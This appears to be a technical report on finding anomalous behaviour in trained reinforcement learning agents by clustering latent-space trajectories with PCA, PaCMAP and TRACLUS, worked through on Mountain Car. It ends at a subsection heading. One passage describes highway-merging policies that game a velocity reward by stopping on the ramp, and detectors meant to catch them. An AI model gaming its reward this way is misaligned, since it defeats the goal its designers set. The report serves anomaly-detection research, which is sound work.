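# Detecting anomalous behaviour in trained reinforcement learning agents by clustering trajectories in latent space

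## Agents, trajectories and what counts as anomalous

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. To find out what a trained agent has learned to do, people usually start with its average score, but an average can hide some behaviour. If the agent is a neural network, they can try to find this hidden behaviour by recording the network's internal activity while the agent works, grouping similar stretches of activity, and examining any stretch that fits no group or looks unusual within its group.

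He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, tested an agent on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The agent loses one point per time step, and a run that lasts 200 steps counts as a failure. In 100 test runs, the agent got the car out 99 times, with an average score of −129.8. A two-hour search for failures, repeated five times, then found an average of about 167 starts per search from which the same agent ran out of time. The average score barely reflects such failures. The one failed run in the 100 scored −200 while the others averaged about −129, which lowered the mean by 0.7 points, well within its margin of error of 2.8.

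Ordinary testing becomes impractical for rarer failures, because being confident that a failure rate is below some ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000, so finding a single fall by random testing would take about a third as many episodes as training did. The researchers trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, less capable versions of the agent and used it to pick risky starting postures. This search found a fall in a median of 33 episodes. It could be that much faster only because the risk was concentrated in particular starting conditions.

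### A car in a valley

Mountain Car is simple enough to write out in full, and it supplies most of the vocabulary. A *state* is the situation the agent faces at one moment. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a widely used library of test environments, the state is two numbers, the car's position $x$ (from −1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity $v$ (at most 0.07 in either direction). An *action* is what the agent does in that state: push left, do nothing or push right, coded as $a = 0, 1, 2$. The next state then follows from

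$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

The middle term is the engine and the last term is gravity. The valley floor lies near $x = -0.52$, where the cosine is zero, and the goal is a flag at 0.5. Between roughly −0.39 and 0.39, gravity is stronger than the engine, so a car that starts at rest near the floor and drives straight for the flag stalls and rolls back. It has to reverse up the left slope first and gather speed on the way down, and perhaps rock back and forth more than once. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* allows any push between full left and full right and has a stronger engine (0.0015 rather than 0.001), but the car still has to rock.

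The *reward* is −1 at every time step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so a higher return means a quicker escape. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to the flag or to the 200-step limit. The car usually starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. After training, the policy is a neural network with fixed weights. A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of points recorded during one episode. If the points are positions and velocities, the trajectory of a successful run loops outward as the car rocks higher, then leaves through the side where the flag stands.

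The first layer of an agent's neural network takes in the state, the last layer outputs the action, and those in between are the *hidden layers*. Each unit in a hidden layer produces one number, its activation, so a layer of 64 units turns a state into a list of 64 numbers. The space of all such lists is the layer's *latent space*, and the sequence of points an episode produces in that space is a *latent trajectory*. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024), which applied this approach to Mountain Car, used the second-to-last layer.

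That choice makes sense because the last layer computes the action from those 64 numbers alone, so any difference in the policy's response to two states must already be present in them. But two states can lie far apart in latent space and still lead to the same action, so distance there is at best a rough measure of difference in behaviour.

### Clustering, with and without leftovers

Clustering sorts points into groups of similar points without predefined labels. The best-known method is k-means. According to the *Clustering* guide for the scikit-learn software library, k-means divides samples into K separate clusters, each represented by its mean, and tries to minimise the sum of squared distances from the samples to their clusters' means. The user has to choose K in advance.

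Density-based methods look for regions where points are crowded together, and can leave isolated points out of any cluster. *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) introduced DBSCAN, the most influential of these methods. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours inside the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within their radius, and DBSCAN labels the remaining points "noise". The clusters can have any shape, which matters for trajectories because they tend to form long curved bands.

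K-means with K = 2 splits the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.5, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 into two groups. It puts 3.5 in the upper group, whose mean is nearer, and this lowers that mean from 5.1 to 4.7. A density-based method with a radius of 0.3 finds the same two groups but leaves 3.5 out of both. The second result is more useful for finding anomalies, although one could get something similar from k-means by flagging points far from their own group's mean.

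A point labelled "noise" is not necessarily an anomaly, because the label depends on the algorithm's settings. With a radius of 2, the same value of 3.5 has three neighbours and joins the upper group. TRACLUS, the algorithm that Remman and Lekkas applied to pieces of latent trajectories, can also leave pieces out of every cluster, and which ones it leaves out depends on its settings.

### Four meanings of "anomalous"

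Researchers use "anomalous" loosely, in at least four senses. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often treat "anomaly detection" and "out-of-distribution detection" as the same thing, and that some of their definitions conflict.

One kind of anomaly is a rare state. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines abnormal states as those "beyond the scope of an RL policy". Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish two causes. A sensory anomaly, such as dust on a robot's camera, corrupts what the agent observes without changing the environment. A semantic anomaly, such as a change in gravity, alters how the environment responds. Neither describes the agent's choices. Suppose a tester places the car at position −1.1, already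 moving right at velocity 0.05. No ordinary run passes through that state, because the wall at −1.2 leaves too little room to gain the speed. Yet the car can reach the flag if the agent makes the obvious response and just pushes right.

**A rare response to a common state.** A policy might push left first from nearly every start around −0.5, but push right from a narrow range of positions. These states are ordinary, and only the response is unusual. It may add a few steps, or none. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term "policy anomaly" for a more drastic version, in which a microdrone with a faulty navigation system starts to take one particular action with probability 0.9 wherever it is.

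An agent's response can count as anomalous if a better one was available. In one episode of the Mountain Car study, changing only the car's first action raised the return from 17 to 22, which under that study's scoring means arriving five steps sooner. To find many such cases, He et al. trained a second policy on recordings of the first agent's test runs, started both from the same states, and counted the starts where the second policy got a higher return. They found about 3,752 such starts in Mountain Car.

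That number includes any difference, even a single step, and many of the starting states were close together. When He and colleagues divided each dimension of the starting states into 100 intervals, the cases fell into about 58 cells. But if only the starting position varies, as they describe, those cells cover more than half of the range, so doing worse than an available alternative was closer to normal than exceptional for this agent. Mean returns also reveal little here. A challenger with a better mean return (−126.6 against −128.2) exposed fewer cases, about 2,144.

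A policy's results on other cases can sometimes suggest that it could have succeeded where it failed. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool, counts a failure as a bug if the policy solves a harder version of the same case. In Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, setting the pole closer to upright exposed over 100 such bugs.

An agent's behaviour can count as anomalous when it departs from that of a trusted reference policy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to control cars merging onto a highway, and rewarded high average velocity when the real aim was short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently, which kept the highway moving and left the passengers stuck. To detect this without access to the real aim, Pan and colleagues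 used a trusted policy that humans had verified as acceptable, though not the best possible. At regular steps of a run, they compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same state, and combined the differences into a score.

Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing gets 50%. All three reported detectors fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks. On a simulated pandemic response, one scored 88.1% and another 45.2%. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. *OIL-AD* (2024) also uses a reference, but replaces the trusted policy with a set of decision sequences from normal agents and treats every sequence outside the set as anomalous.

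In the highway example, a policy that stops on the ramp every time is consistent, so its trajectories would presumably form a dense, unremarkable cluster. Clustering one policy's own trajectories can reveal rare states and rare responses, but it cannot show that the policy's normal behaviour is the problem without some outside comparison. Behaviour that departs from a reference is also not necessarily worse. After He and colleagues fine-tuned their Mountain Car agent on the challenger's better runs, its mean return rose from −129.8 to −125.4, yet a detector that used the original agent as its reference could reasonably have flagged the improved version.

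In all four meanings, an anomaly is behaviour that departs from a stated reference, and it need not be harmful. The reference may be the states seen in training, the policy's usual responses, the best known alternative or a policy that people trust. The claim that an agent behaved anomalously is hard to test until someone specifies the reference.

### A similar name for a different task

A search for "reinforcement learning" and "anomaly detection" mostly turns up work that uses reinforcement learning to build the detector. *Toward Deep Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2020) trains an agent to pick out anomalies in a partly labelled data set, with a reward for each one it finds. *CroTad* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to detect anomalous vehicle routes, where an anomaly might be a taxi driver's detour to raise the fare. Its vocabulary overlaps considerably with that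 of this report, because it also cuts trajectories into pieces, clusters them in a learned space and treats the sparse regions as suspect. But its trajectories are those of vehicles, whereas this report is about detecting anomalies in the behaviour of the trained agent itself, using methods that need not involve reinforcement learning.

### From recording to checked finding

Remman and Lekkas applied all five steps of the method to one policy, though they did the flagging by eye, helped by their knowledge of the car's physics.

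1. **Record.** Run the policy from many starting states and store the activations of the chosen hidden layer at every time step, together with the states and actions. Each episode yields one latent trajectory.
2. **Compress.** Reduce the number of dimensions. Distances become less informative as dimensions multiply, and many units in a layer duplicate one another or never change.
3. **Cluster.** Group the latent trajectories, or pieces of them, by similarity. The working hypothesis is that each cluster matches a *behaviour mode*, a consistent way of acting in a certain kind of situation.
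4. **Flag.** Choose a reference and a rule, and mark what departs from it. Candidates include pieces that fit no cluster, but also pieces inside a cluster that lead somewhere different from their neighbours.
5. **Check.** Return to the environment, rerun the episode from the same start with a different action, and compare the returns. Mountain Car has no randomness after the start, so with a fixed policy any difference comes from the changed action. In a noisy environment one pair of runs proves little. For a version of their test with random wind, He and colleagues ran each policy five times from every start and counted a case only when the challenger's advantage was statistically significant.

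## Recording latent trajectories and reducing their dimensions

To record a latent trajectory, a tester runs the policy and keeps a copy of what its second-to-last layer outputs at every time step. If $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $z_t$ the vector that the layer produces from it, the latent trajectory is

$$Z = (z_1, z_2, \dots, z_T), \qquad z_t = f(s_t),$$

where $f$ stands for all the layers but the last. If that layer has 64 units, a 90-step episode becomes a table of 90 rows and 64 columns. The tester does not have to retrain anything, and can even compute the vectors afterwards from a log of the states.

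### Why this layer groups states by response

In many policies for continuous control, the output layer is linear except for a final squashing step. Before squashing, the action is $a = Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a vector of constants. For two latent vectors $z$ and $z'$ the constants cancel, so

$$\|a - a'\| = \|W(z - z')\| \le \|W\|\,\|z - z'\|.$$

The norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If it equals 2 and two latent vectors lie 0.1 apart, the actions differ by at most 0.2. The usual squashing function, tanh, never increases a difference, so the bound also holds for the final action. A similar bound holds for distances between raw states, but it uses the product of all the layers' norms, which is usually too large to be useful.

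For finding anomalies, the bound is more useful as a minimum distance between latent vectors. If the policy's actions in two states differ by 1, the latent vectors of those states must be at least $1/\|W\|$ apart. The latent vector for a rare response to a common state therefore cannot coincide with those for the usual responses, however similar the states look.

States that get the same action, however, need not be close together in latent space. Mountain Car has a single action, so $W$ is one row of 64 weights, and $z$ can move in 63 independent directions without changing the action. A clustering algorithm still counts differences along those directions in full when it measures distance, so it can put states that get identical actions in different clusters. One could measure distance along $W$ alone, but that would amount to clustering the actions.

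The bound also covers only one time step. Two cars that push equally hard now may be in different places ten steps later if only one has the speed to clear the hill. In a policy with discrete actions, $Wz + b$ gives one score per action, so two nearly identical vectors can lead to different actions when the top two scores are almost tied.

A more basic limit applies to any network without memory. Since $z_t$ is a function of $s_t$, two visits to the same state produce the same vector, whatever happened before. The hidden layers can stretch some differences between states and shrink others, but they cannot add information that the state lacks. In Mountain Car the state is just two numbers, so all the latent vectors lie on a curved two-dimensional surface inside the 64-dimensional space. Anything that clustering finds there is already present in position and velocity. What the latent space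 contributes is a different weighting, one that reflects the policy's responses. (In a network with recurrent memory, $z_t$ depends on earlier states too, and this argument no longer holds.)

### Choices that decide what a recording can contain

Activations can also be recorded from layers before the second-to-last one. Earlier layers are closer to the input, so clusters of their activations tend to reflect what the states look like. The bound on actions also loosens with each additional layer between the recorded layer and the output.

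Many training methods also produce a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. Its second-to-last layer obeys the same inequality, with predicted values in place of actions. States with very different predicted values must therefore lie apart in this layer, even if the agent takes the same action in both. A tester who suspects that the agent misjudges its situation has reason to record the value network, while the policy network is the natural choice for finding unusual actions.

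The starting states matter at least as much. Remman and Lekkas took 100 starts from a uniform grid over positions from −1.25 to 0.5 and velocities from −0.07 to 0.07, instead of the usual starts at rest near the valley floor. This covers the state space well, including corners that ordinary episodes never reach. But the density of the recorded points partly reflects the grid, so a sparse region is not necessarily one that the agent seldom visits in normal use. Finding what is unusual in ordinary operation requires recording ordinary episodes.

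Remman and Lekkas trained their policy with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm whose policies draw each action from a probability distribution. They recorded trajectories using the mean action at every step, so each start gives one reproducible trajectory. Sampling the actions would have changed which states came next, though not the latent vector of any given state. If the agent samples its actions in use, a recording of mean actions will not include the unlucky draws and their consequences.

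### The Atari maps of 2016

Researchers used activations to study agents' behaviour well before anyone clustered trajectories of those activations. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks that played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. A deep Q-network takes in recent game frames and estimates the future reward for each available action. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states and reduced them to 50 dimensions with a linear method. They then applied t-SNE, a nonlinear method that produces a map and tends to keep close neighbours close. They coloured the map by features such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen, and examined the game frames corresponding to each cluster.

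In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks at the top of the screen, the clusters matched stages of a plan. In some, the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and in others it was keeping the ball above the bricks. One cluster existed only because of a bug in the game emulator, which let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. When the researchers coloured the map by time, they found that the agent repeatedly returned to states with a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any. Across several games, the opening states formed tight, separate clusters with wrong value estimates, and the researchers suggested changing the blank frames that pad the start of each game.

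Looking for points that fit no cluster would not have found any of these anomalies, because the emulator bug had its own cluster and the loop was a heavily visited region. People had to look at the frames to recognise them.

Zahavy and colleagues also clustered the states automatically by running a version of k-means on the t-SNE coordinates and the value estimate. They had tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but chose the t-SNE coordinates because using them was fast and gave nice results. Any distortion from t-SNE could therefore carry over into the clusters. The newer method that Remman and Lekkas used has the same problem.

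### Distances in many dimensions, and what PCA does about them

Researchers usually reduce dimensions because the distances between points become relatively more similar as the number of dimensions grows. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per dimension. If the $D$ dimensions are independent and equally variable, the mean of that sum grows like $D$ but its standard deviation only like $\sqrt{D}$. For normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/D}$ times the mean, or 100% of it in 2 dimensions, 18% in 64 and 3% in 2,000. When nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart, a fixed neighbour radius includes almost every point or almost none. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failure of several early embedding methods to this effect, because they tried to preserve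 raw distances.

It is less clear how much of this applies to latent vectors, because the calculation assumes independent dimensions and the 64 activations in Mountain Car all depend on the same two numbers. Remman and Lekkas found that several units were constant or highly correlated with others. A constant unit adds nothing to any distance, so the loss of contrast is probably much milder than it would be with 64 independent dimensions. Correlated units count the same feature more than once. If ten units copy a feature, it weighs ten times as much in the squared distance as a feature carried by one unit.

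Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear way to reduce dimensions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the most variable direction at right angles to the first, and so on. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th direction, the explained-variance rule keeps the smallest number $m$ of directions for which

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D} \ge \tau.$$

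Remman and Lekkas chose a threshold $\tau$ of 99.9% by trial and error, and 13 components met it. Needing 13 components for a two-dimensional surface suggests that the surface bends strongly, since PCA uses only straight axes.

At such a high threshold, PCA barely changes the distances. The average squared distance between pairs of points is proportional to the total variance, so dropping 0.1% of the variance lowers that average by 0.1%. PCA reduces later computation, but it does little to restore contrast and doesn't remove the double counting.

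Retained variance is an average, so it can also hide the points that matter here. Suppose one recorded step in a thousand deviates in a direction in which no other steps vary, by as much as a typical point's distance from the centre of the data. That direction holds about 0.1% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 99.9% may well discard it. A simple precaution is to reconstruct every vector from the retained components, measure its distance from the original, and inspect the vectors with the largest errors.

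Remman and Lekkas used PCA only to choose the number of dimensions, then used PaCMAP to produce the 13 coordinates they clustered. The 99.9% figure therefore describes the linear PCA projection and does not measure how much the PaCMAP coordinates retained.

### How PaCMAP works

Wang and colleagues designed PaCMAP (Pairwise Controlled Manifold Approximation Projection) to preserve both local structure, meaning which points are neighbours, and global structure, meaning how the neighbourhoods are arranged. Like t-SNE, it starts from an initial placement of the points and moves them step by step to reduce a loss. It differs mainly in which pairs of points it pulls together or pushes apart.

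With default settings, every point $i$ gets ten near pairs, five mid-near pairs and twenty further pairs. The near pairs join it to its nearest neighbours under the scaled distance $\|x_i - x_j\|^2/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the average distance from $i$ to its fourth, fifth and sixth nearest neighbours. For each mid-near pair, the algorithm draws six points at random and takes the second closest to $i$. The further pairs join $i$ to randomly chosen non-neighbours. If $y_i$ is the position of point $i$ in the new space and $\tilde d_{ij} = \|y_i - y_j\|^2 + 1$, the loss is

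$$w_{N}\sum_{\text{near}}\frac{\tilde d_{ij}}{10+\tilde d_{ij}} \;+\; w_{M}\sum_{\text{mid-near}}\frac{\tilde d_{ij}}{10000+\tilde d_{ij}} \;+\; w_{F}\sum_{\text{further}}\frac{1}{1+\tilde d_{ij}}.$$

The first two terms shrink as a pair moves together, and the third shrinks as a pair moves apart. For example, a pair at a squared distance of 10 has $\tilde d = 11$. Before weighting, it contributes $11/21 \approx 0.52$ to the loss as a near pair, $11/10011 \approx 0.0011$ as a mid-near pair and $1/12 \approx 0.083$ as a further pair. Remman and Lekkas print the definition of $\tilde d$ without the 1 that the original definition adds. Their version would give 0.50, 0.0010 and 0.091.

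The mid-near term has a strong early effect, though it looks negligible, because its weight starts at 1,000. This weight falls steadily to 3 over the first 100 iterations, while near pairs have a weight of 2 and further pairs a weight of 1. The slope of each term determines how strongly it moves the points. At a squared distance of 10, a mid-near pair initially pulls about twice as hard as a near pair, which sets the broad layout. For iterations 101 to 200, near and mid-near pairs both have a weight of 3, and near pairs pull more than 200 times as hard as mid-near pairs at that distance. In the last 250 iterations the mid-near weight is zero, so only neighbours attract each other, and the repulsion between further pairs sharpens the gaps between groups.

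The original distances are used only to select the pairs, which matters for anomaly detection. The loss pulls the two points in a near pair together equally strongly whether they were originally 0.1 or 10 apart. Every point gets ten near pairs, even if it has nothing around it, and dividing by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ deliberately evens out differences in local spacing. The default starting layout comes from PCA and so carries some information about distance, but no term in the loss rewards keeping an isolated point isolated.

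### What embeddings do to groups and to density

TRACLUS, which runs next, is a density-based method, and nonlinear embeddings are often bad at preserving density even when they preserve neighbours well.

In *DR-SNE*, Kazanskii (2026) measured how well several methods preserve relative density. The test estimates the density around each point from the distance to its 30th nearest neighbour, before and after the embedding, and correlates the two rankings. A score of 1 means the embedding kept the order from sparsest to densest, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The comparison included UMAP, a popular relative of t-SNE, and DensMAP, a variant of UMAP with an added term for density.

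| Data | t-SNE | UMAP | PaCMAP | DensMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three artificial clusters of different spread | 0.201 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.893 |
| Artificial helix with uneven spacing | 0.533 | 0.649 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits) | 0.795 | 0.546 | 0.517 | 0.865 |
| Images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.485 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 0.776 |
| Shuttle | 0.078 | −0.018 | −0.098 | 0.770 |

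On the three artificial clusters, PaCMAP kept the groups apart and scored 0.961 out of 1 on a standard measure of neighbourhood preservation, but its density ranking was close to random. The helix most resembles a latent trajectory in these tests because it is one continuous curve, and t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP all broke it into several pieces. A clustering algorithm run on those pieces could report a boundary between behaviour modes where the original curve has no break.

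These numbers are for two-dimensional embeddings and come from a single independent researcher. On MNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, every method scored about zero, including those built to preserve density, so the measure seems to fail on some data. But the settings probably did not put PaCMAP at a disadvantage, since Kazanskii tuned every method to preserve a closely related measure of local crowding.

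Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) also warn in *DMT-Dens* that t-SNE may expand densely sampled regions and contract the sparse parts of continuous trajectories, and that UMAP may exaggerate the separation between groups. Density-aware methods have drawbacks too. On the clothing images, *ScaleMAP* (2026) reports that DensMAP explained 58% of the variation in density, compared with 5% for UMAP, but left 3.48% of the points disconnected, compared with 0.11%, and recovered only 7.0% of each point's original neighbours, compared with 13.3%. The extra disconnected points make DensMAP a doubtful improvement for someone looking for isolated points.

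Embeddings can also hide real outliers. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, define the extremity of an outlier as roughly the gap between it and the rest of the data, divided by the diameter of the rest. They prove that for large data sets no t-SNE map can show an extremity above about 3.3, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice the maps seldom showed more than 0.2. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the others, while PCA kept most of them separate. Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers.

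They attribute this to t-SNE guaranteeing every point a minimum share of attraction to others, which pulls even remote points towards the rest. In preliminary experiments they found some related faults in UMAP, but they did not report tests of PaCMAP. PaCMAP's ten near pairs per point look like a similar guarantee, though, so one should expect some of the same behaviour until someone tests it.

This is compatible with the good results that Wang and colleagues published for PaCMAP. They tested whether a classifier could still recognise labelled groups after the embedding, and whether random triplets of points kept their order of distances. Neither test measures density. PaCMAP had the best triplet score of the five methods on MNIST, but it was only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing, so distances between far-apart clusters in such a map are not very reliable.

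It is also uncertain how far these results carry over to 13 dimensions, since Wang and colleagues tested PaCMAP only in two. Extra dimensions leave more room, which should reduce the need to tear continuous structures apart, but PaCMAP would still discard the original distances.

### Checking an embedding before clustering it

The easiest check is to run the embedding again with another random seed. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a case where UMAP, with identical settings, split one class of nerve-fibre data in two on one run and kept it whole on another. A score of how well separated the clusters look could only rank one map above the other. A comparison with the original neighbour relations was needed to show that the split was an artefact.

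Varying the settings is just as important. Wang and colleagues found PaCMAP fairly insensitive to its starting layout, but changing the number of near pairs could alter the result significantly. With more near pairs, clusters became more compact, and a map of a mammoth skeleton lost the detail of its feet. Remman and Lekkas also found that this setting mattered most. They drew two-dimensional maps for many candidate values and chose the value whose map separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories structured. This is risky because it favours maps that exaggerate separation, and the best setting in two dimensions may not be the best in 13.

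The most informative check is to cluster the original latent vectors too. Boundaries that appear both with and without the embedding are unlikely to be products of PaCMAP. Remman and Lekkas made this comparison and got more than twice as many clusters with PaCMAP as without it. They took this as a sign that PaCMAP arranges the data in a way that suits TRACLUS, but left the reason to future work. An embedding that splits continuous paths would also produce extra clusters, so the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Repeating the embedding would help, because accidental splits should appear in different places from run to run.

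The tester can check a single suspicious point by measuring the distance from its original latent vector to its nearest neighbours in the full latent space. Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024) took a similar approach in a later study of a simulated moon lander, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*. They used two-dimensional PaCMAP maps to pick out failed and successful episodes that began close together, but measured the distances their method depended on in the full latent space. They caution that positions in a PaCMAP map are arbitrary and that its axes have no units.

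## How TRACLUS cuts trajectories into segments and clusters them

Two latent trajectories can share a section even if they differ overall. One Mountain Car episode may start high on the left slope and another at rest on the valley floor, yet both may end with the same run up to the flag. A method that compares whole episodes would place them far apart and miss the shared ending. Van der Hoog, Ost and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Greedy Discrete Subtrajectory Clustering*, give the everyday example of two people who live in different places but drive the same route to work.

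This is why TRACLUS clusters parts of trajectories. Lee, Han and Whang (2007), in *Trajectory Clustering*, developed it with hurricane tracks and animal movements in mind, and *A Survey on Trajectory Data Management, Analytics, and Learning* (2020) lists it as the most cited trajectory clustering algorithm. Lee and colleagues considered a simpler method, trimming each trajectory to its interesting part and clustering what remained, but rejected it because it is hard to know in advance which parts are useless and because trimming rules out unexpected results. The second reason is especially relevant to anomaly detection, where the tester is looking for unexpected behaviour.

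TRACLUS first replaces each trajectory with a chain of straight segments, then clusters the segments from all the trajectories together. One trajectory can therefore pass through several clusters, which suits an agent that switches between behaviour modes within an episode.

### Where to cut

A good place to cut a trajectory is where it changes direction sharply. More cuts make the chain of segments follow the original more closely but also make it less compact. Lee and colleagues balance closeness and compactness with the minimum description length principle from information theory, according to which the best description of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits, counting both the simplified description and the corrections needed to recover the data from it.

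Let $p_1, p_2, \dots$ be the points of a trajectory and $p_{c_1}, \dots, p_{c_m}$ the points where TRACLUS cuts it, with the first and last points included. The hypothesis $H$ is the chain of segments between those cuts, and the data $D$ are the original steps. The two costs are

$$L(H) = \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \log_2 \operatorname{len}(p_{c_j}p_{c_{j+1}}),$$

$$L(D|H) = \sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\;\sum_{k=c_j}^{c_{j+1}-1} \Big[\log_2 d_\perp(p_{c_j}p_{c_{j+1}},\, p_kp_{k+1}) + \log_2 d_\theta(p_{c_j}p_{c_{j+1}},\, p_kp_{k+1})\Big].$$

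The first term depends on the lengths of the segments. The second depends on how far each original step departs from its segment in position ($d_\perp$) and direction ($d_\theta$), two distances defined in the next subsection. Lee and colleagues use lengths instead of endpoint coordinates so that moving a whole trajectory does not change where it is cut.

For a path through (0,0), (10,1) and (20,0), dropping the middle point leaves one segment of length 20, which takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits to encode. Each original step differs from this segment by 1 in position and 1 in direction, and since $\log_2 1 = 0$, the four corrections add no bits. Keeping both steps takes $2\log_2 10.05 \approx 6.7$ bits, so TRACLUS drops the point. If the middle point is at (10,2) instead, each correction adds 1 bit. The single segment then takes 8.3 bits, compared with 6.7 for the two steps, so TRACLUS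 cuts the path at the middle point.

Finding the set of cuts with the shortest description length would mean considering every subset of the points, so TRACLUS uses a greedy scan. It starts at the first point and extends a candidate segment one point at a time. At each point, it compares the description length of a single straight segment to that point with that of keeping all the original steps. If the straight segment has the longer description, TRACLUS cuts at the previous point and starts again from that cut.

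Lee and colleagues describe the scan as linear-time because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of points, although a comparison on a long candidate segment also has to go through every step since the last cut. The scan can stop too early. If a straight segment to the fourth point fails the comparison, the scan never tests the one to the fifth, which might have passed. In the researchers' experience, about 80% of the scan's solution also appears in the exact one, but they don't give the data behind this figure. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the exact solution's cuts the scan misses.

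The formula is also sensitive to units, which matters more for latent trajectories than for hurricane tracks. Lee and colleagues encode lengths to a precision of 1, which suits distances well above 1. If the path with the sharper bend shrinks tenfold, it keeps its shape but runs through (0,0), (1,0.2) and (2,0). The middle point is now only 0.2 from the single segment, and the logarithm of 0.2 is negative. Taken literally, the formula gives the single segment a description length of −8.3 bits, against about 0.06 for the two steps, so the cut disappears. An implementation that rounds negative values up to zero would restore the cut.

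Latent coordinates have no natural unit and PaCMAP's scale is arbitrary, so the number of segments depends partly on a scale that nobody chose for segmentation. Remman and Lekkas report implementing TRACLUS as originally described and do not mention rescaling. It is worth repeating the segmentation at a few scales.

Implementations can also differ because the paper's printed formula adds up the logarithms of the individual distances, while its worked illustration adds up the distances first and then takes the logarithm. Both versions lead to the same decisions in the examples above, but they can differ considerably on long segments, because the formula adds logarithms for every step and the illustration adds only two per segment.

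### The distance between two segments

To compare two segments, TRACLUS calls the longer one $L_i$ and the shorter one $L_j$, and projects both endpoints of $L_j$ onto the line through $L_i$. Let $\ell_{\perp1}$ and $\ell_{\perp2}$ be the distances from those endpoints to their projections, and $\ell_{\parallel1}$ and $\ell_{\parallel2}$ the distances from each projection to the nearer end of $L_i$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions of travel, the three component distances are

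$$d_\perp = \frac{\ell_{\perp1}^2+\ell_{\perp2}^2}{\ell_{\perp1}+\ell_{\perp2}}, \qquad d_\parallel = \min(\ell_{\parallel1}, \ell_{\parallel2}), \qquad d_\theta = \begin{cases}\|L_j\|\sin\theta & \text{if } \theta < 90^\circ\\ \|L_j\| & \text{if } \theta \ge 90^\circ.\end{cases}$$

The total distance is a weighted sum, $w_\perp d_\perp + w_\parallel d_\parallel + w_\theta d_\theta$. The weights all default to 1, which Lee and colleagues say generally works well.

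Suppose one segment runs from (0,0) to (10,0) and another from (2,1) to (6,4). The second is shorter, with length 5.

- Its endpoints lie 1 and 4 units above the first segment, so the perpendicular distance is $(1 + 16)/(1 + 4) = 3.4$. An ordinary average would be 2.5, but this formula gives more weight to the larger gap.
- The endpoints project to 2 and 6 on the first segment. The nearer ends are 2 and 4 units away, so the parallel distance is 2.
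- The second segment rises 3 units over its length of 5, so $\sin\theta = 0.6$ and the angle distance is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$.

The total distance is $3.4 + 2 + 3 = 8.4$. If the second segment ran the other way, from (6,4) to (2,1), the first two components would stay the same, but the angle would exceed 90°. The angle distance would then be the segment's full length, 5, and the total would be 10.4. The distance therefore separates paths that pass through the same region in opposite directions, such as those of a car gaining speed and a car losing it.

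One drawback of the parallel distance is that it grows as a short segment slides from the end of a long one towards its middle. Lee and colleagues chose the minimum of the two lengths so that tracking errors that break a segment into pieces would not distort the distance much. Suppose a long segment runs from (0,0) to (10,0). A piece from (0,1) to (2,1) is at a total distance of 1 from it, while a piece from (4,1) to (6,1) is at a total distance of 5, although both run in the same direction as the long segment and one unit away. With a small neighbour radius, TRACLUS could label the second piece as noise. A tester who finds an isolated short segment should therefore check whether a long one runs beside it.

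### Short segments, and why the distance is not a metric

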